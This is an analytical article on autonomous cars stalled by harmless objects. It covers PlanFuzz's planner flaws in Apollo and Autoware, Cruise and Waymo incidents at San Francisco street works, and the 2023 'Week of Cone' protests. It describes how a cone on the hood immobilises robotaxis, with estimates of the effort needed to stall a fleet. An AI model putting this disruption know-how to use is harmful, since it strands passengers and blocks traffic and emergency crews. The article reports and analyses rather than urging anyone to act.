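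Wan and colleagues expected to find such flaws because the incentives favour caution. One fatal crash can bring lawsuits and end a company's programme, whereas a needless stop usually delays traffic by a few minutes. Wan gave the same explanation to NPR in 2023, when activists were stopping San Francisco's robotaxis with cones. He said developers can make a car extremely conservative because a safety violation is so serious, but sometimes "even though it's safe it will fail to drive normally", according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*.

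The more promising of their proposed fixes is a buffer that changes with speed, since a slow car needs less room. If the buffer shrank from 0.4 m at normal speed to 0.2 m at walking pace, the 2.7 m lane would leave a corridor of 2.3 m, and the car could creep through. Such a buffer is not simple to set, because the right value also depends on the size of the car, the state of the road and what else is moving nearby. The researchers left this for future work.

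The PlanFuzz paper also suggests detecting suspicious arrangements of objects. This seems less useful, because the objects are harmless whoever put them there. A car that recognized an attack but had no permitted path would stay where it was, though it could alert its operator sooner.

Wan and colleagues report no response from the developers of either system, so it is unclear whether anyone fixed the flaws because of their work.

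A recent test of Autoware's successor casts doubt on one reason developers might have for keeping these rules strict, that the caution reliably prevents crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe on 14 simulated driving tasks, and it passed six. It tended to be too cautious in five of those six. It overreacted in 81% of cases when another car cut in, and it kept too far from a stopped vehicle partly blocking its lane in 67% of cases.

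The same software hit pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk in 79% of cases. Its estimated crash rate was about one per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times that of human drivers. A planner can evidently stop needlessly in one situation and drive dangerously in another, so needless stops are poor evidence that it is safe. In the tests, Autoware.Universe also stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts. Liu and colleagues reported this to the developers, who fixed it.

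### Later tests, and planners that learn

Testers have paid less attention to overcaution than to collisions. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls overcaution irrational when conditions are right for a car to proceed, and notes that testing work rarely addresses it. The study's method relies on the idea that adding vehicles irrelevant to a manoeuvre should not change what the car does, which is close to the PlanFuzz rule.

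Tests that look for needless stops still find them. *SafePlanner* (2026) reports 68 cases in which a car became immobile or collided while borrowing another lane. It also describes a car that could not reach its destination because two lanes were 3.88 m apart, 8 cm more than the software's fixed threshold of 3.8 m. Apollo's buffer likewise stopped a car over a difference of a few centimetres.

Harmless objects can also stop a car by confusing its perception, which PlanFuzz excluded by design. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) placed bins, benches, trees and other roadside objects around a simulated Apollo car, following official placement guidelines. They needed no access to the code. Apollo broke 15 of the 24 traffic laws they tested, mostly by hesitating or failing to proceed. In one case, an arrangement of bins overloaded its perception, and it mistook a red light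 for green. Their rules kept fixed objects more than 0.6 m from a main road, too far for Apollo's 0.4 m buffer to reach into the lane. Lawfully placed street furniture would therefore rarely trigger the buffer flaw, but a work zone might, because crews place cones along the edge of the open lane.

Other security researchers try to corrupt the sensor readings, for example by making lidar register a car that isn't there. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on self-driving cars, drones and ground robots, and found that faking an object within 5 m of a modern lidar remains difficult. Semantic denial of service avoids this difficulty because it uses real objects that the sensors detect correctly. Better sensors would therefore not fix the flaws that PlanFuzz found.

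The planners in the 2022 study all follow rules written by programmers. Wan and colleagues thought planners that learn from data were still too experimental, but that their search could be adapted to them. Learned planners have no single line of code that sets the buffer to 0.4 m, but they can still misjudge clearance. *RAPiD* (2026) shows one steering sharply around a vehicle that blocks part of its lane and nearly sideswiping it. In another scene, the planner passes a parked vehicle safely but keeps drifting into the oncoming lane instead of returning to its own.

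These are the opposite of Apollo's mistakes, but they are only examples chosen to show the advantages of a rival planner, and they don't establish that learned planners are generally less cautious. A bolder planner could still stop needlessly if it had learned to wait behind certain objects from drivers who had good reason to. A developer would have to find this behavior by experiment, because the code would contain no threshold to inspect.

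### How much applies to Waymo and Cruise

PlanFuzz provides no direct evidence about either company. KQED also noted, when it reported Wan's remarks, that he had used open-source data. The researchers argue that their results are still relevant to industry because Baidu was among the leading developers and the US Department of Transportation used Autoware in its own vehicles. Similar flaws elsewhere are therefore plausible, but a commercial robotaxi may run quite different code, and even the same check would be harmless with a better-chosen buffer.

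Dynamic testing of this kind also cannot prove that a planner is free of flaws. It finds examples of layouts that cause a stop but does not identify all of them, and PlanFuzz did not vary the roads in its recordings. These planners may therefore have more flaws than the nine it found.

"Permanent" also needs qualification, because the simulated cars had no remote assistance. Wan and colleagues reply that such help can fail, as it did in Chandler, but it could still turn many of these stops into short delays.

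The Chandler incident fits PlanFuzz's definition only in part. PlanFuzz looks for objects that a planner should ignore, but the car could not ignore the cones at the first corner, because they closed a lane. The cones between intersections are a closer match, since they stood at the edge of an open lane. But a row of cones on one side requires a buffer only on that side. In a typical 3.6 m highway lane, Autoware's 1.2 m buffer would leave 2.4 m, which is enough for the car if it can shift sideways. Clearance alone probably doesn't explain that stall, unless Waymo's buffer was larger or the lane was unusually narrow.

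## San Francisco, 2022–2023: Waymo and Cruise stalls at street works

Outsiders could not run PlanFuzz on Waymo's or Cruise's planners, but people in San Francisco could watch the cars at real street works. Both companies started driverless operations there in 2022. Even the city does not know how often cones, barricades or temporary lane changes then stalled the cars.

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers, asked how many times driverless Cruise and Waymo cars had stopped unexpectedly in San Francisco for any reason. The city replied in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023) that it didn't know, because the companies did not disclose the number.

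A few incidents at street works are on record, and nobody seems to have provoked them. In most, the car drove in among the workers instead of stopping in front of the cones.

### Five incidents at street works

In 2023 Cruise and Waymo both wanted the CPUC's permission to sell rides all over San Francisco at any hour. The city asked for a slower expansion and supported its case with four incidents at street works. It described them in three documents by SFMTA (the city's transport agency), SFCTA (its county transportation authority) and the San Francisco Planning Department. *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Waymo* (2023) describes the one incident that involved a Waymo. The other three involved Cruises. *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise* (2023) describes the March incident, and *San Francisco's Motion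 to Stay Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise* (2023) describes those of 17 May and 5 June. The fifth incident comes from a video that circulated on Twitter in early June.

| Date in 2023 | Car | Place | What the car did | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Waymo | A construction site | Drove into the middle of the site | It stopped by itself, just short of an open trench where city employees were working |
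| 22 March, 4:42 a.m. | Cruise | Near Clay and Polk streets | Entered a construction zone closed off with cones | Not stated |
| 17 May | Cruise | Near 22nd Avenue and Ocean Avenue | Entered a work zone, left, then came back twice | A flagger stepped in front of it |
| Early June | Cruise | An intersection under construction | Stood in the intersection and blocked traffic | Not stated |
| 5 June | Cruise | Near Bacon and Cambridge streets | Entered a work zone | A flagger stepped in front of it |

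The city's descriptions don't include how long any of these cars was in the way. SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023) gives a range from minutes to hours for unplanned stops of every cause. Cruise reported 177 vehicle retrievals to the CPUC, with an average response time of 14 minutes. The city objected that Cruise had not explained when it began measuring that time. If Cruise measured only from its decision to send somebody, the cars blocked the road for longer than 14 minutes on average.

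### The Cruise in the intersection

Only the car in the intersection looks like a stall. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) includes it, the Chandler ride and the Waymo at the trench among six press reports cited to support the remark that even the simplest work zones stump self-driving cars.

Three outlets described the video. Dnistran (2023), in *Cruise Robotaxi Gets Stuck In The Middle Of An Intersection*, reported that a driverless Chevrolet Bolt had got stuck in an intersection that was under construction. PowerNation's *Robotaxi Causes Traffic Jam After Attempting To Drive Through Construction Site* places the intersection downtown and says the car had failed to recognize that the road it was trying to take was closed. Teslarati's *Elon Musk responds to Cruise robotaxi's intersection mishap* adds that the car was already stopped when the recording began, with a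 man with a stop sign in front of it and heavy equipment steering around it. None of the three reports explains how long the car stayed there or how it got out.

The stop sign makes the scene harder to judge, because a worker who holds one up wants traffic to wait, so waiting may have been correct. Ghosh and colleagues show a similar sequence from another work zone, where a worker displays "STOP" and later turns the sign to "SLOW". A car there has to wait several seconds and then go, even though the cones and barriers around it have not changed.

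The San Francisco video can be read in at least three ways. The Cruise may have obeyed the worker's sign, but mistakenly done so in the middle of the intersection. The worker may already have waved it on, and it failed to respond. Or it may have stalled first, and the worker then brought his sign over to direct traffic. PowerNation's explanation fits the last of these best, since a car whose planned road is closed could easily run out of permitted paths halfway through a turn. But PowerNation doesn't attribute the explanation to Cruise, and the video was filmed from outside the car, so it can't show the planned route.

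Elon Musk, whose company Tesla was developing a rival system, responded to the video by calling Cruise's approach "extremely brittle to local conditions". This repeats the complaint about prebuilt maps, and the video is no better evidence for it than the Chandler video was.

The video and the city's incident of 5 June are probably separate events, although their dates are close. Dnistran wrote early on 6 June that the video had been online for a couple of days, and the corner of Bacon and Cambridge streets is well south of downtown. If they were the same event, the record would contain four incidents and no clear stall.

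### Cars that drove in

The other four cars all entered an area that a crew had taken over. Entering such an area is the opposite of stalling, but misreading a row of cones can lead to either mistake, as at the coned-off right turn described earlier.

The car's entry into a coned-off zone near Clay and Polk streets best fits a misreading of the cones. It may have missed them altogether, but cones are among the easiest street objects to detect. The Waymo at the trench also seems to have failed to recognize the site's boundary, and it stopped for the hole, or for the people in it, only when it was almost there. A stop that late is much less reassuring for someone standing in the trench than for the car's passengers.

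On 17 May a flagger blocked a Cruise car's path at a work site. The car left, circled the block and returned to the site two more times. A human driver turned away by a flagger would know that the street was closed, but the Cruise apparently kept a route that led through it. Brad Templeton suspected something similar in Chandler, where the Waymo seemed to treat each new set of cones as a new problem. The cause in San Francisco could be different. The car may have recorded the obstruction but classed it as temporary, like a double-parked van, or remote staff may have sent it round again.

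According to the city, Cruise claimed that each of its cars builds on what all the others have learned. That may have been true of software updates over weeks or months, but the car in this episode evidently got no warning about a closure it had encountered only minutes earlier.

The flaggers near Ocean Avenue and Bacon Street stopped the cars by standing in front of them. This works because the planning software will not drive into a person the car has detected. It is a bad method for road workers, who have to trust that a car that has just failed to detect the cones will detect the person behind them. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported that activists found in July that placing a traffic cone on the hood also stopped the cars.

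It also leaves the flagger with a stopped car and no quick way to tell it where to go. Nicholson and colleagues complained that eye contact, simple gestures and face-to-face conversation are much faster than the substitutes the companies offered. Their example was a traffic officer, who cannot safely leave an intersection to talk to a remote advisor about one vehicle, but a flagger holding back a line of cars has the same problem. They added that both Cruise and Waymo had cited errors by their remote advisors when reviewing sample incidents with the city. The wrong advice in Chandler was evidently not an isolated case, although they did not specify whether any of these errors happened at street works.

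### Why the record has so few stalls

Four entries and one possible stall don't show that entries were four times as common as stalls. A crew remembers a car that drives up to its trench and has good reason to report it. When a car stops in front of cones, the person who complains is likely to be the driver behind, who may see only a robotaxi blocking the lane.

San Francisco sorted its 2022 reports of stopped driverless cars by place but not by cause, so a stall at a row of cones would be counted only as an unplanned stop. The city began collecting these reports after managers at its emergency department noticed in late May 2022 that people were calling 911 about driverless cars in the way. SFMTA and its partners gathered the calls together with social media posts and press stories, and later added reports from city employees. Of the 92 incidents reported between 29 May and the end of the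 year, 19% were in intersections and 88% were on streets with public transport.

In the May filings, the city wrote that Cruise's cars fail to navigate routine occurrences such as construction lane closures, and it listed intrusions into construction zones among the new kinds of incident since January. It did not say how many times either had happened. It used almost the same sentence about Waymo, so the wording looks more like a shared draft than a separate finding about each company.

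SFMTA, SFCTA and the San Francisco Planning Department counted 24 reports of all kinds in January 2023 and 87 in April. By 7 August that year, the Fire Department had logged about 50 written reports of interference with its work, according to Nicholson and colleagues. It is unknown how many of these reports concerned cones or barricades.

Reports about Cruise rose from 19 in February to 59 in March. More cars on the road, a bad software version, or more people knowing where to complain could have caused the increase, so it doesn't establish that the cars were getting worse. The city acknowledged that some parts of Cruise's driving might be improving. It also thought that the reports covered only a small minority of incidents, because most people who get stuck behind a robotaxi never report it to officials.

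### Rates without a denominator

San Francisco logged 74 incidents with Cruise cars from June to November 2022. Over the same months, Cruise reported about 373,000 miles of driverless testing to California's Department of Motor Vehicles and about 53,000 miles to the CPUC, though some miles may appear in both totals. The rate was therefore roughly one logged incident for every 5,000 to 5,800 miles, depending on the overlap.

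Reports about street works can only be part of the total, so their rate was lower, possibly far lower. If the city was right about how much went unreported, the actual rate of stalls at street works could still have been higher than one in 5,000 miles. A range that wide is little help in judging whether the cars could cope with cones.

Failures should be counted per work zone encountered rather than per mile, but the city's log contains only the failures. Five bad encounters out of 50 would mean that a robotaxi cannot handle road works, while five out of 50,000 might compare well with human drivers, who also take wrong turns at cones. Waymo later gave a figure for how many work zones its cars pass each day, but the city had no such figure in 2023.

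Under its first permit, Cruise could sell rides only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and 81% of the Cruise reports with a known time came from between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. The city could not determine whether the cars had more trouble in the dark or just drove more then. If San Francisco's road crews work mostly by day, these cars had met relatively few of them, and extending the service to daytime would increase encounters with cones and flaggers faster than it increased miles driven.

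The incidents also do not support a ranking of the two companies. Cruise accounts for four of the five, but it also had about twice as many reports overall from January to April 2023, 154 against Waymo's 79. With so few cases at street works, one more Waymo incident would change the comparison. The agencies wrote that they could not effectively compare the companies' performance.

In January 2023, SFMTA proposed that companies report the location and duration of every unplanned stop in a travel lane, along with all their driverless miles. The proposal didn't ask for the cause of each stop, but the city could have inferred some causes by comparing the locations with its own records of street closures and construction permits. This would have identified stalls at planned works but missed many at short repairs.

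In June, SFMTA pointed out that the state's existing data collection requirements captured none of the incidents in SFMTA's log. The CPUC still approved the expansion of Waymo's and Cruise's services on 10 August. It acknowledged that Cruise's cars had interfered with street construction workers, among others. SFMTA, SFCTA and the San Francisco Planning Department later complained that the approval still did not require Cruise to report such incidents.

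San Francisco was arguing a case and chose its most alarming examples, so its figures deserve some caution. But the companies had logs that could have corrected those figures, including the location of every stop, and they asked the CPUC to keep most of their detailed operating data confidential. That makes it hard to sympathize much with a complaint that the city's picture was one-sided.

### Cruise's defence and its end

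Cruise defended unplanned stops in general and didn't address construction separately. According to SFMTA's summary, the company considered such a stop an appropriate and safe response. The city replied that a stop that avoids a crash isn't evidence of safe driving if the car created the danger. Both can be right at street works. Stopping was clearly the best thing the Waymo could do at the edge of the trench, but the car should never have been there. Cruise's argument is weaker when a car stops in front of a coned-off lane with nobody in its way, because a wide turn or another route would avoid any danger that the stop does.

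Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, nevertheless said in July 2023, when the fleet numbered 390, that the city could absorb at least several thousand of its cars. Days after the CPUC's vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck on its way to an emergency (Hetzner, 2023). California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi business.

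## San Francisco, July 2023: activists put cones on hoods

In July 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel began stopping Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their hoods, a tactic its members called coning. The group announced a "Week of Cone", filmed the results and invited everyone else in the city to try it.

### A protest timed to a state vote

Safe Street Rebel opposes cars in general. According to Vice's *Week of Cone*, the group formed during the pandemic to keep roads such as the Great Highway free of cars, and it saw robotaxis as another way for car makers to keep the city dependent on cars. Thubron (2023) reports in *San Francisco protestors are disabling autonomous vehicles using traffic cones* that the group also claimed in its video that robotaxi companies work with police to record everyone without consent.

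A member of the group complained to Vice that the cars were getting pushier, inching into crosswalks where they used to stop completely for pedestrians. But coning works only on a car that stops when in doubt, so one way to defeat it would be to make the cars bolder, which could worsen the behavior the member complained about.

The campaign began on 5 July, eight days before a planned CPUC vote on letting both companies charge for driverless rides at any hour.

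The group had found the trick by accident. A few members out walking one night saw a robotaxi that seemed to be disabled, with a cone on its hood. They couldn't tell whether the cone had stopped the car or somebody had put it there to mark a breakdown, so they tried putting a cone on a hood themselves.

Taylor quotes the video's instructions, which were to find a cone, place it gently on the hood and make sure the car was empty. The Drive's *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones* repeats the group's joke that the cone turns the car into a unicorn. The joke helped the campaign get attention. Four days after the launch, one of the group's tweets had about 4.6 million views and some 35 media outlets had asked for interviews, according to Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site.

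Members were supposed to leave a car alone if it was occupied, at a bus stop, or in the middle of an intersection. They wanted to be "provocative" without being disruptive, but it is hard to stop a car without blocking someone. For *Anonymous protesters immobilize driverless cars using traffic cones*, an August radio report, NPR's Kerr watched two members cone a Waymo as it turned a corner at a busy intersection. The car stayed in the middle of the street.

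### The night of 8 July

Mission Local's reporter joined the group on Saturday 8 July, its fourth night out that week. Four members met at Duboce Park at about 9.30 p.m. with bicycles and cones. The park is on the Wiggle, a flat zigzag of streets that cyclists use to avoid the hills, and the group was annoyed to see about eight robotaxis there in 45 minutes.

The first car the activists spotted was too far away to reach. They then put cones on the hoods of a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle of Steiner Street. At 10:40 p.m. they coned a second Cruise at Fell and Baker streets, and at 11 they stopped for the night.

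The activists also tried to cone a Waymo with a passenger inside, because the windows were too dark for them to see her. She swore at them. If they had placed the cone, she might have been stuck much as Joel Johnson was in Chandler. This was one of four attempts, and it went against the group's main rule, which was to leave passengers alone. Afterwards they agreed to say "clear" once they were sure that a car was empty.

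The cones had the name of PG&E, the local utility, on them. Members said they used only abandoned cones and never took one that was marking a hazard. A reader commenting under the article asked how they could know. A cone that looks abandoned may be the only warning of a hole or an overhead hazard.

### What ten cars a night amounts to

By its own count, the group stopped about ten vehicles on its best night that week, and it sometimes noticed it had caught the same Cruise car twice. Members said a company crew could arrive in as little as ten minutes. Cruise reported to the CPUC an average response time of 14 minutes for retrieving vehicles. Ten cars stopped for at least ten minutes each would total at least 100 vehicle-minutes, or 140 if the crews took 14 minutes on average.

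Waymo had about 100 cars out at any time and Cruise about 300 at night, according to the NPR report that KQED carried in August. Ten stops would affect at most 2.5% of those 400 cars. The activists took up about 0.05% of the 192,000 vehicle-minutes the cars were available over an eight-hour night. These figures support Cruise's statement to Vice that the conings had no significant impact on its service.

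Coning still takes little effort. Anyone can hold a robotaxi by standing in front of it, as road workers had already discovered, but only for as long as they stand there. A cone takes a few seconds to place and keeps the car stopped after the person leaves. The company then has to send somebody across the city to remove it.

Stopping cars on a larger scale would be harder. On 8 July four people stopped three cars in an hour and a half, or two an hour. If each rescue took ten minutes, activists would have to cone 240 cars an hour to keep 40 cars, a tenth of the night fleet, stopped continuously. At the 8 July pace, that would take 120 groups of four, or 480 people. Fewer people would probably be enough, because the rescue crews would fall behind and each stop would last longer. The number needed would depend on how many crews the companies had on call.

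### Why the car stops

NPR asked both companies why a cone disables their cars, and neither answered. A Waymo spokesperson told Mission Local that the activists' understanding of how the vehicles operate was "incorrect" but didn't say what was wrong with it. Reporters had watched cones stop the cars, so Waymo may have meant that a coned car is waiting as designed rather than disabled, or that the activists were wrong about why it stops. A company also has a decent reason not to explain, since a full explanation would tell people other ways to stop its cars.

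A cone directly in front of the windscreen may stop the car because the software treats it as a closure at that spot, with no way round. Mission Local gave a simpler explanation, that the cars treat cones as sure signs of an emergency. This is hard to believe as stated, because cones are everywhere, as the activists said in their video, and a car that stopped for every one would barely get down the street.

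The activists thought that the cone partly blocked the lidar on the roof, and Hackaday's *Coning Cars for Fun and Non-Profit* (2023) also describes the cone as obstructing sensors and cameras. How much a cone hides depends on where the sensor is. If a sensor were 1.5 m behind a cone and level with it, and the cone were 25 cm wide at that height, it would hide about 10 degrees of the view. At 30 m, that is a strip 5 m across, wider than a traffic lane. A car that had lost that much of its view of the road ahead should stop. A sensor on the roof would see over most cones and lose much less.

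IFLScience guessed that a safety mechanism stops the car when it detects an object on the hood or in front of it. This fits what is publicly known about planners. Apollo's lane check, for instance, required 40 cm of clearance from static objects. A cone on the hood leaves no clearance on any path, and because it moves with the car, backing away wouldn't help. A planner that required this clearance would wait until somebody removed the cone.

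There is also a good reason for a robotaxi to stop when something is on its hood. A reader of security researcher Bruce Schneier's *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (2023) pointed out that the alternative is a robotaxi that keeps driving while dragging a large branch or a downed wire. Later that year, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, the accident discussed in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

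A fourth possibility is that the car reacts to the people rather than the cone. Masked figures run into the road and reach over the hood, so it would make sense for the car to stop and wait for an inspection in case someone is tampering with it. No press account offers direct evidence for this. Cruise staff are unlikely to have been watching and stopped the cars themselves, because the company's remote centre in Arizona intervened only when a car requested help, so the software must have detected a problem first.

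An object touching the car seems the most likely cause. Both fleets stopped even though different companies wrote their software, which suggests a general precaution more than a special rule about cones. The Truth About Cars' *SF Residents Disable Autonomous Vehicles With Traffic Cones* adds that, according to the group's videos, any fairly large object on the hood will work, and cones are easy to find and unlikely to cause damage. A successful test with another object would be strong evidence against the emergency explanation, but the article doesn't mention one.

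### How to tell the explanations apart

A few simple trials on a closed road would distinguish between the explanations. For each explanation, the table gives the result to expect if only that explanation applied.

| Trial | Cone means emergency | Cone blocks a sensor | Object touches the car | Car detects tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a plain box the size of a cone on the hood | Drives on | Stops | Stops | Stops |
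| Put a cone on the hood that is too short to block any sensor | Stops | Drives on | Stops | Stops |
| Leave a cone in the road before the car arrives, with room to pass | Stops | Drives round | Drives round | Drives round |
| Put a cone on the hood before the car's systems start | Stays put | Stays put | Stays put | Sets off |

Several causes could operate at once, which would make the results harder to interpret. A cone can both block a sensor and touch the car, and the two companies' cars may have stopped for different reasons.

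Reports disagree about what ends the stop, which would help show its cause. KQED reports that the car stays frozen until somebody removes the cone, whereas Government Technology's *Why Are People Putting Traffic Cones on Self-Driving Cars in San Francisco?* says that it stays put until a maintenance worker resets its systems. If the car drove away once a passer-by removed the cone, the cone itself was holding it. If the car still waited for a technician, the cone had triggered a fault or alarm that continued after its removal. That would fit tampering or a sensor fault better than a simple lack of clearance, and it would also mean that neighbours couldn't shorten the stalls by removing the cones.

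NPR's reporter saw the car's side lights start flashing orange once the cone was on the hood. That looks more like a minimal risk condition than an ordinary wait behind an obstacle. Waymo and Cruise could have determined which it was from their logs, which should show whether a sensor reported a blockage, whether the perception system detected a cone, and why the planner rejected each path.

### A cone on the hood and a cone in the road

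A human driver who found a cone on the hood would also stop, so a robotaxi's stopping is weak evidence of how well its software understands its surroundings. The human would then get out and remove the cone, which an empty robotaxi can't do. The historian Margaret O'Mara was therefore only partly right when she told NPR that the protest shows how things in the real world can confound even sophisticated machines.

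Work zones pose a different problem, because the software has to work out what a row of cones means. A cone on the hood isn't part of a row, so a car would have to stop for it even if it read work zones perfectly, and misreading them might not delay the stop. Stopping for the cone also isn't the semantic denial of service that PlanFuzz looked for, because driving off with a loose cone on the hood isn't safe.

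Brad Templeton, who had written about the Chandler stall, made a similar argument in a comment on Schneier's post. He wrote that developers deliberately make these cars ultra-cautious in their early years, so coning exposes "hardly a security flaw", and that the cars will get more tolerant of strange things in time. Another commenter, Clive Robinson, replied that it is a security problem because nobody in the car can clear the hood. He doubted that tolerance would help, since a car that drove off with the cone would be carrying an insecure load that might fall into somebody's path.

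Robinson has the stronger argument. Templeton is right that the car isn't making a mistake when it stops, but an attacker can still exploit the stop because anyone can trigger it and the car can't end it. Making the car more tolerant of objects on its hood might help with a leaf or a flyer, but the fix for a large cone has to be a quicker way to remove it.

Coning is more a problem of recovering a stopped robotaxi than of perception. Remote staff can advise the car about lanes or paths, but they can't remove the cone, so the length of the blockage depends on how far away the nearest roadside crew is.

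### What the companies and the city replied

Waymo called coning vandalism and said it would report any unwanted interference with its cars to law enforcement. Vice asked how placing a cone could be vandalism under California law if it caused no damage, and had received no answer by publication. SFist's *Pranksters Claim They Can Stop Self-Driving Cars With Orange Cones* (2023) said the companies' irritation almost suggested the stunt worked.

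Cruise told Taylor that its fleet gave free rides to late-night workers and had delivered more than two million meals to people short of food, and that obstructing the cars interfered with this work and risked causing congestion. It also said that the conings barely affected it. These claims can both be true, because one stopped car can make little difference to a fleet of hundreds while seriously inconveniencing the people behind it.

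SFMTA had complained for months about stopped robotaxis, and now activists who shared its complaint were stopping more of them. In a tweet quoted by Mission Local, the agency declined to endorse any action that might increase the number of disabled cars on the streets, then repeated its concerns about cars that hold up buses and emergency crews.

*Self-Driving Taxis Targeted by Activists in San Francisco* (Hope, 2023) reports that online opinion was split, with many people raising the same objection, that coning could itself harm safety and traffic flow.

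The activists answered that the cars blocked streets without any help. "We don't really need traffic cones to show how vulnerable they are," an organizer told NPR. The group said it had catalogued hundreds of near misses and blunders. In one incident NPR reported, dozens of cars clogged a residential cul-de-sac. The companies didn't deny that their cars sometimes stopped by themselves. In January, Cruise had told Fortune that its cars could "enter a fail state" and pause for a long time, because they are designed to err on the side of caution when the safest path is unclear (*Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers*, 2023).

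This answer shows that the group had a real grievance, but not that the extra stalls were harmless. City agencies counted 87 reports of all kinds about driverless cars in April 2023. At ten stops a night, the group's best, nine nights would have produced about as many stops as there were reports that month. The log missed many unprovoked stops, but ten more a night was still a noticeable addition. Coning may also have made the evidence the group wanted regulators to act on less reliable, because someone reporting a stopped robotaxi may not know whether somebody has just taken a cone off it.

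Supporters of the cars thought the group had picked the wrong target. Cruise pointed to 3 million miles in San Francisco without a death or serious injury, and several cyclists commenting under Mission Local's article said they felt safer around robotaxis than around human drivers. The organizer Thubron quotes argued that safety is not the only question, because even a car that drives better than a person needs wide roads, wears down its tyres and carries cameras everywhere. Handling cones perfectly would not answer that objection either.

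### The vote and the months after it

The CPUC moved the vote from 13 July to 10 August. After more than six hours of public comment, it approved both companies' requests by three votes to one, as Auto Connected Car News' *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2023) reports.

The decision let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Both companies could already give such rides for free (CPUC, 2023), but Cruise could charge for them only at night and in parts of the city, and Waymo could charge only when a safety driver was on board. Much of the coverage suggested a broader decision, and Vice had to correct an article that said the vote authorized a larger fleet. The activists still had reason to expect more cars, since a company that can charge for every ride has a stronger motive to offer more rides.

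Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma voted no. She wanted the companies to explain first how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes, and she asked for a delay until November. John Reynolds, one of the three who voted in favour, had been Cruise's lawyer from 2019 to 2021 and did not recuse himself, according to Mission Local (2023). He conceded in the CPUC's announcement that the data to compare the cars with human drivers did not yet exist, but said he believed in the cars' potential to make roads safer. The announcement doesn't mention the cones. Shiroma objected to what the cars did without interference from activists, and the city raised similar harms when it asked the CPUC to put the decision on hold, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) describes.

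The group behind the Week of Cone had stopped dozens of cars by 25 July, according to KPIX's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023), and promised to continue until the companies faced more accountability. Members were still going out at night in late August, after the vote. By September, researchers had begun to study the hostility. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) mentions the cones alongside people who step in front of the cars to test them, and draws on a theory that individual resistance becomes group resistance once people share the same perceptions and feelings about a technology.

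Regulators took far more cars off the streets than the activists did, and for longer. After a Cruise car collided with a fire truck in August, California's Department of Motor Vehicles made the company halve its fleet. That meant about 150 fewer cars at night, 15 times the most the activists had stopped in one night. The suspension of Cruise's driverless permits in October left Waymo as the activists' main target.

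It is unclear whether a cone on the hood still stops a Waymo in 2026. The closest recent case is from Denver, where a man trapped Waymos about 30 times and threw eggs at them, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. He put cones on the road around the cars "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving", according to the police report quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. But he had also parked his own car in front of them, so the cones may not have been the only thing stopping them.

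## Deliberate stalls after 2023 and the law on them

Since the Week of Cone in 2023, people have also kept Waymos from moving without putting cones on their hoods, by standing in front of them, parking across their path or setting cones on the road around them. In one prank, a crowd ordered so many Waymos to a dead-end street that the cars jammed it. Some people who blocked cars had a grievance against Waymo, while others did it for fun or to get a passenger's phone number.

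### A person in front of the car

At about 10 a.m. on 28 September 2024, a Waymo stopped for a red light at Mission and Ninth streets in San Francisco. A man then stood in front of it to keep it there, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Viral video captures men trapping woman in Waymo* (2024). A second man joined him, and they demanded the phone number of the passenger, a 28-year-old tech worker who gave her name as Amina V. She asked them to move and filmed them from the front passenger seat. The car stayed where it was and displayed a message on its screen, she told The Autopian (*Creeps Block A Waymo Driverless Taxi To Harass Woman Inside*).

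She later wrote that it had lasted only a few minutes, in a post that Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* reproduces. Waymo's rider support staff stepped in to help her, according to the AI Incident Database.

SFist's *Woman In Driverless Waymo Harassed by Bros Wanting Her Phone Number* (2024) describes the second such case in two weeks. The week before, taggers had vandalized a Waymo for several minutes with a man trapped inside. Hoodline (2026) lists another 2024 case, in which a man covered a robotaxi's sensors while passengers were in it. Hoodline found that each time somebody came close to the car, it stopped and stayed in place.

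The most serious injury was to a bystander. In July 2024, a man in San Francisco blocked a Waymo with a passenger inside. When someone filming him told him to let it pass, he attacked that person, who suffered a fractured skull, according to police quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Man filmed in S.F. yelling at Waymo car* (2024).

Crowds have also stalled robotaxis. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) describes men climbing on a Waymo in San Francisco's Marina District shortly before 2 a.m. At one point, three Waymos were stalled. Motor1 reports that a group in Austin, Texas, blocked a Waymo until police made them move away.

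It is hard to fault the car for stopping in any of these cases. A human driver would also stop for a man standing at the bumper, but the man would have to allow for the driver reversing, sounding the horn or edging forward. He can be fairly sure that a Waymo will do nothing. But the rule that trapped Amina V. also protected the San Francisco flaggers who stepped in front of Cruises in 2023. Software that pushed past people it took for harassers would sooner or later push past a road worker.

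### Boxing cars in with cones and other cars

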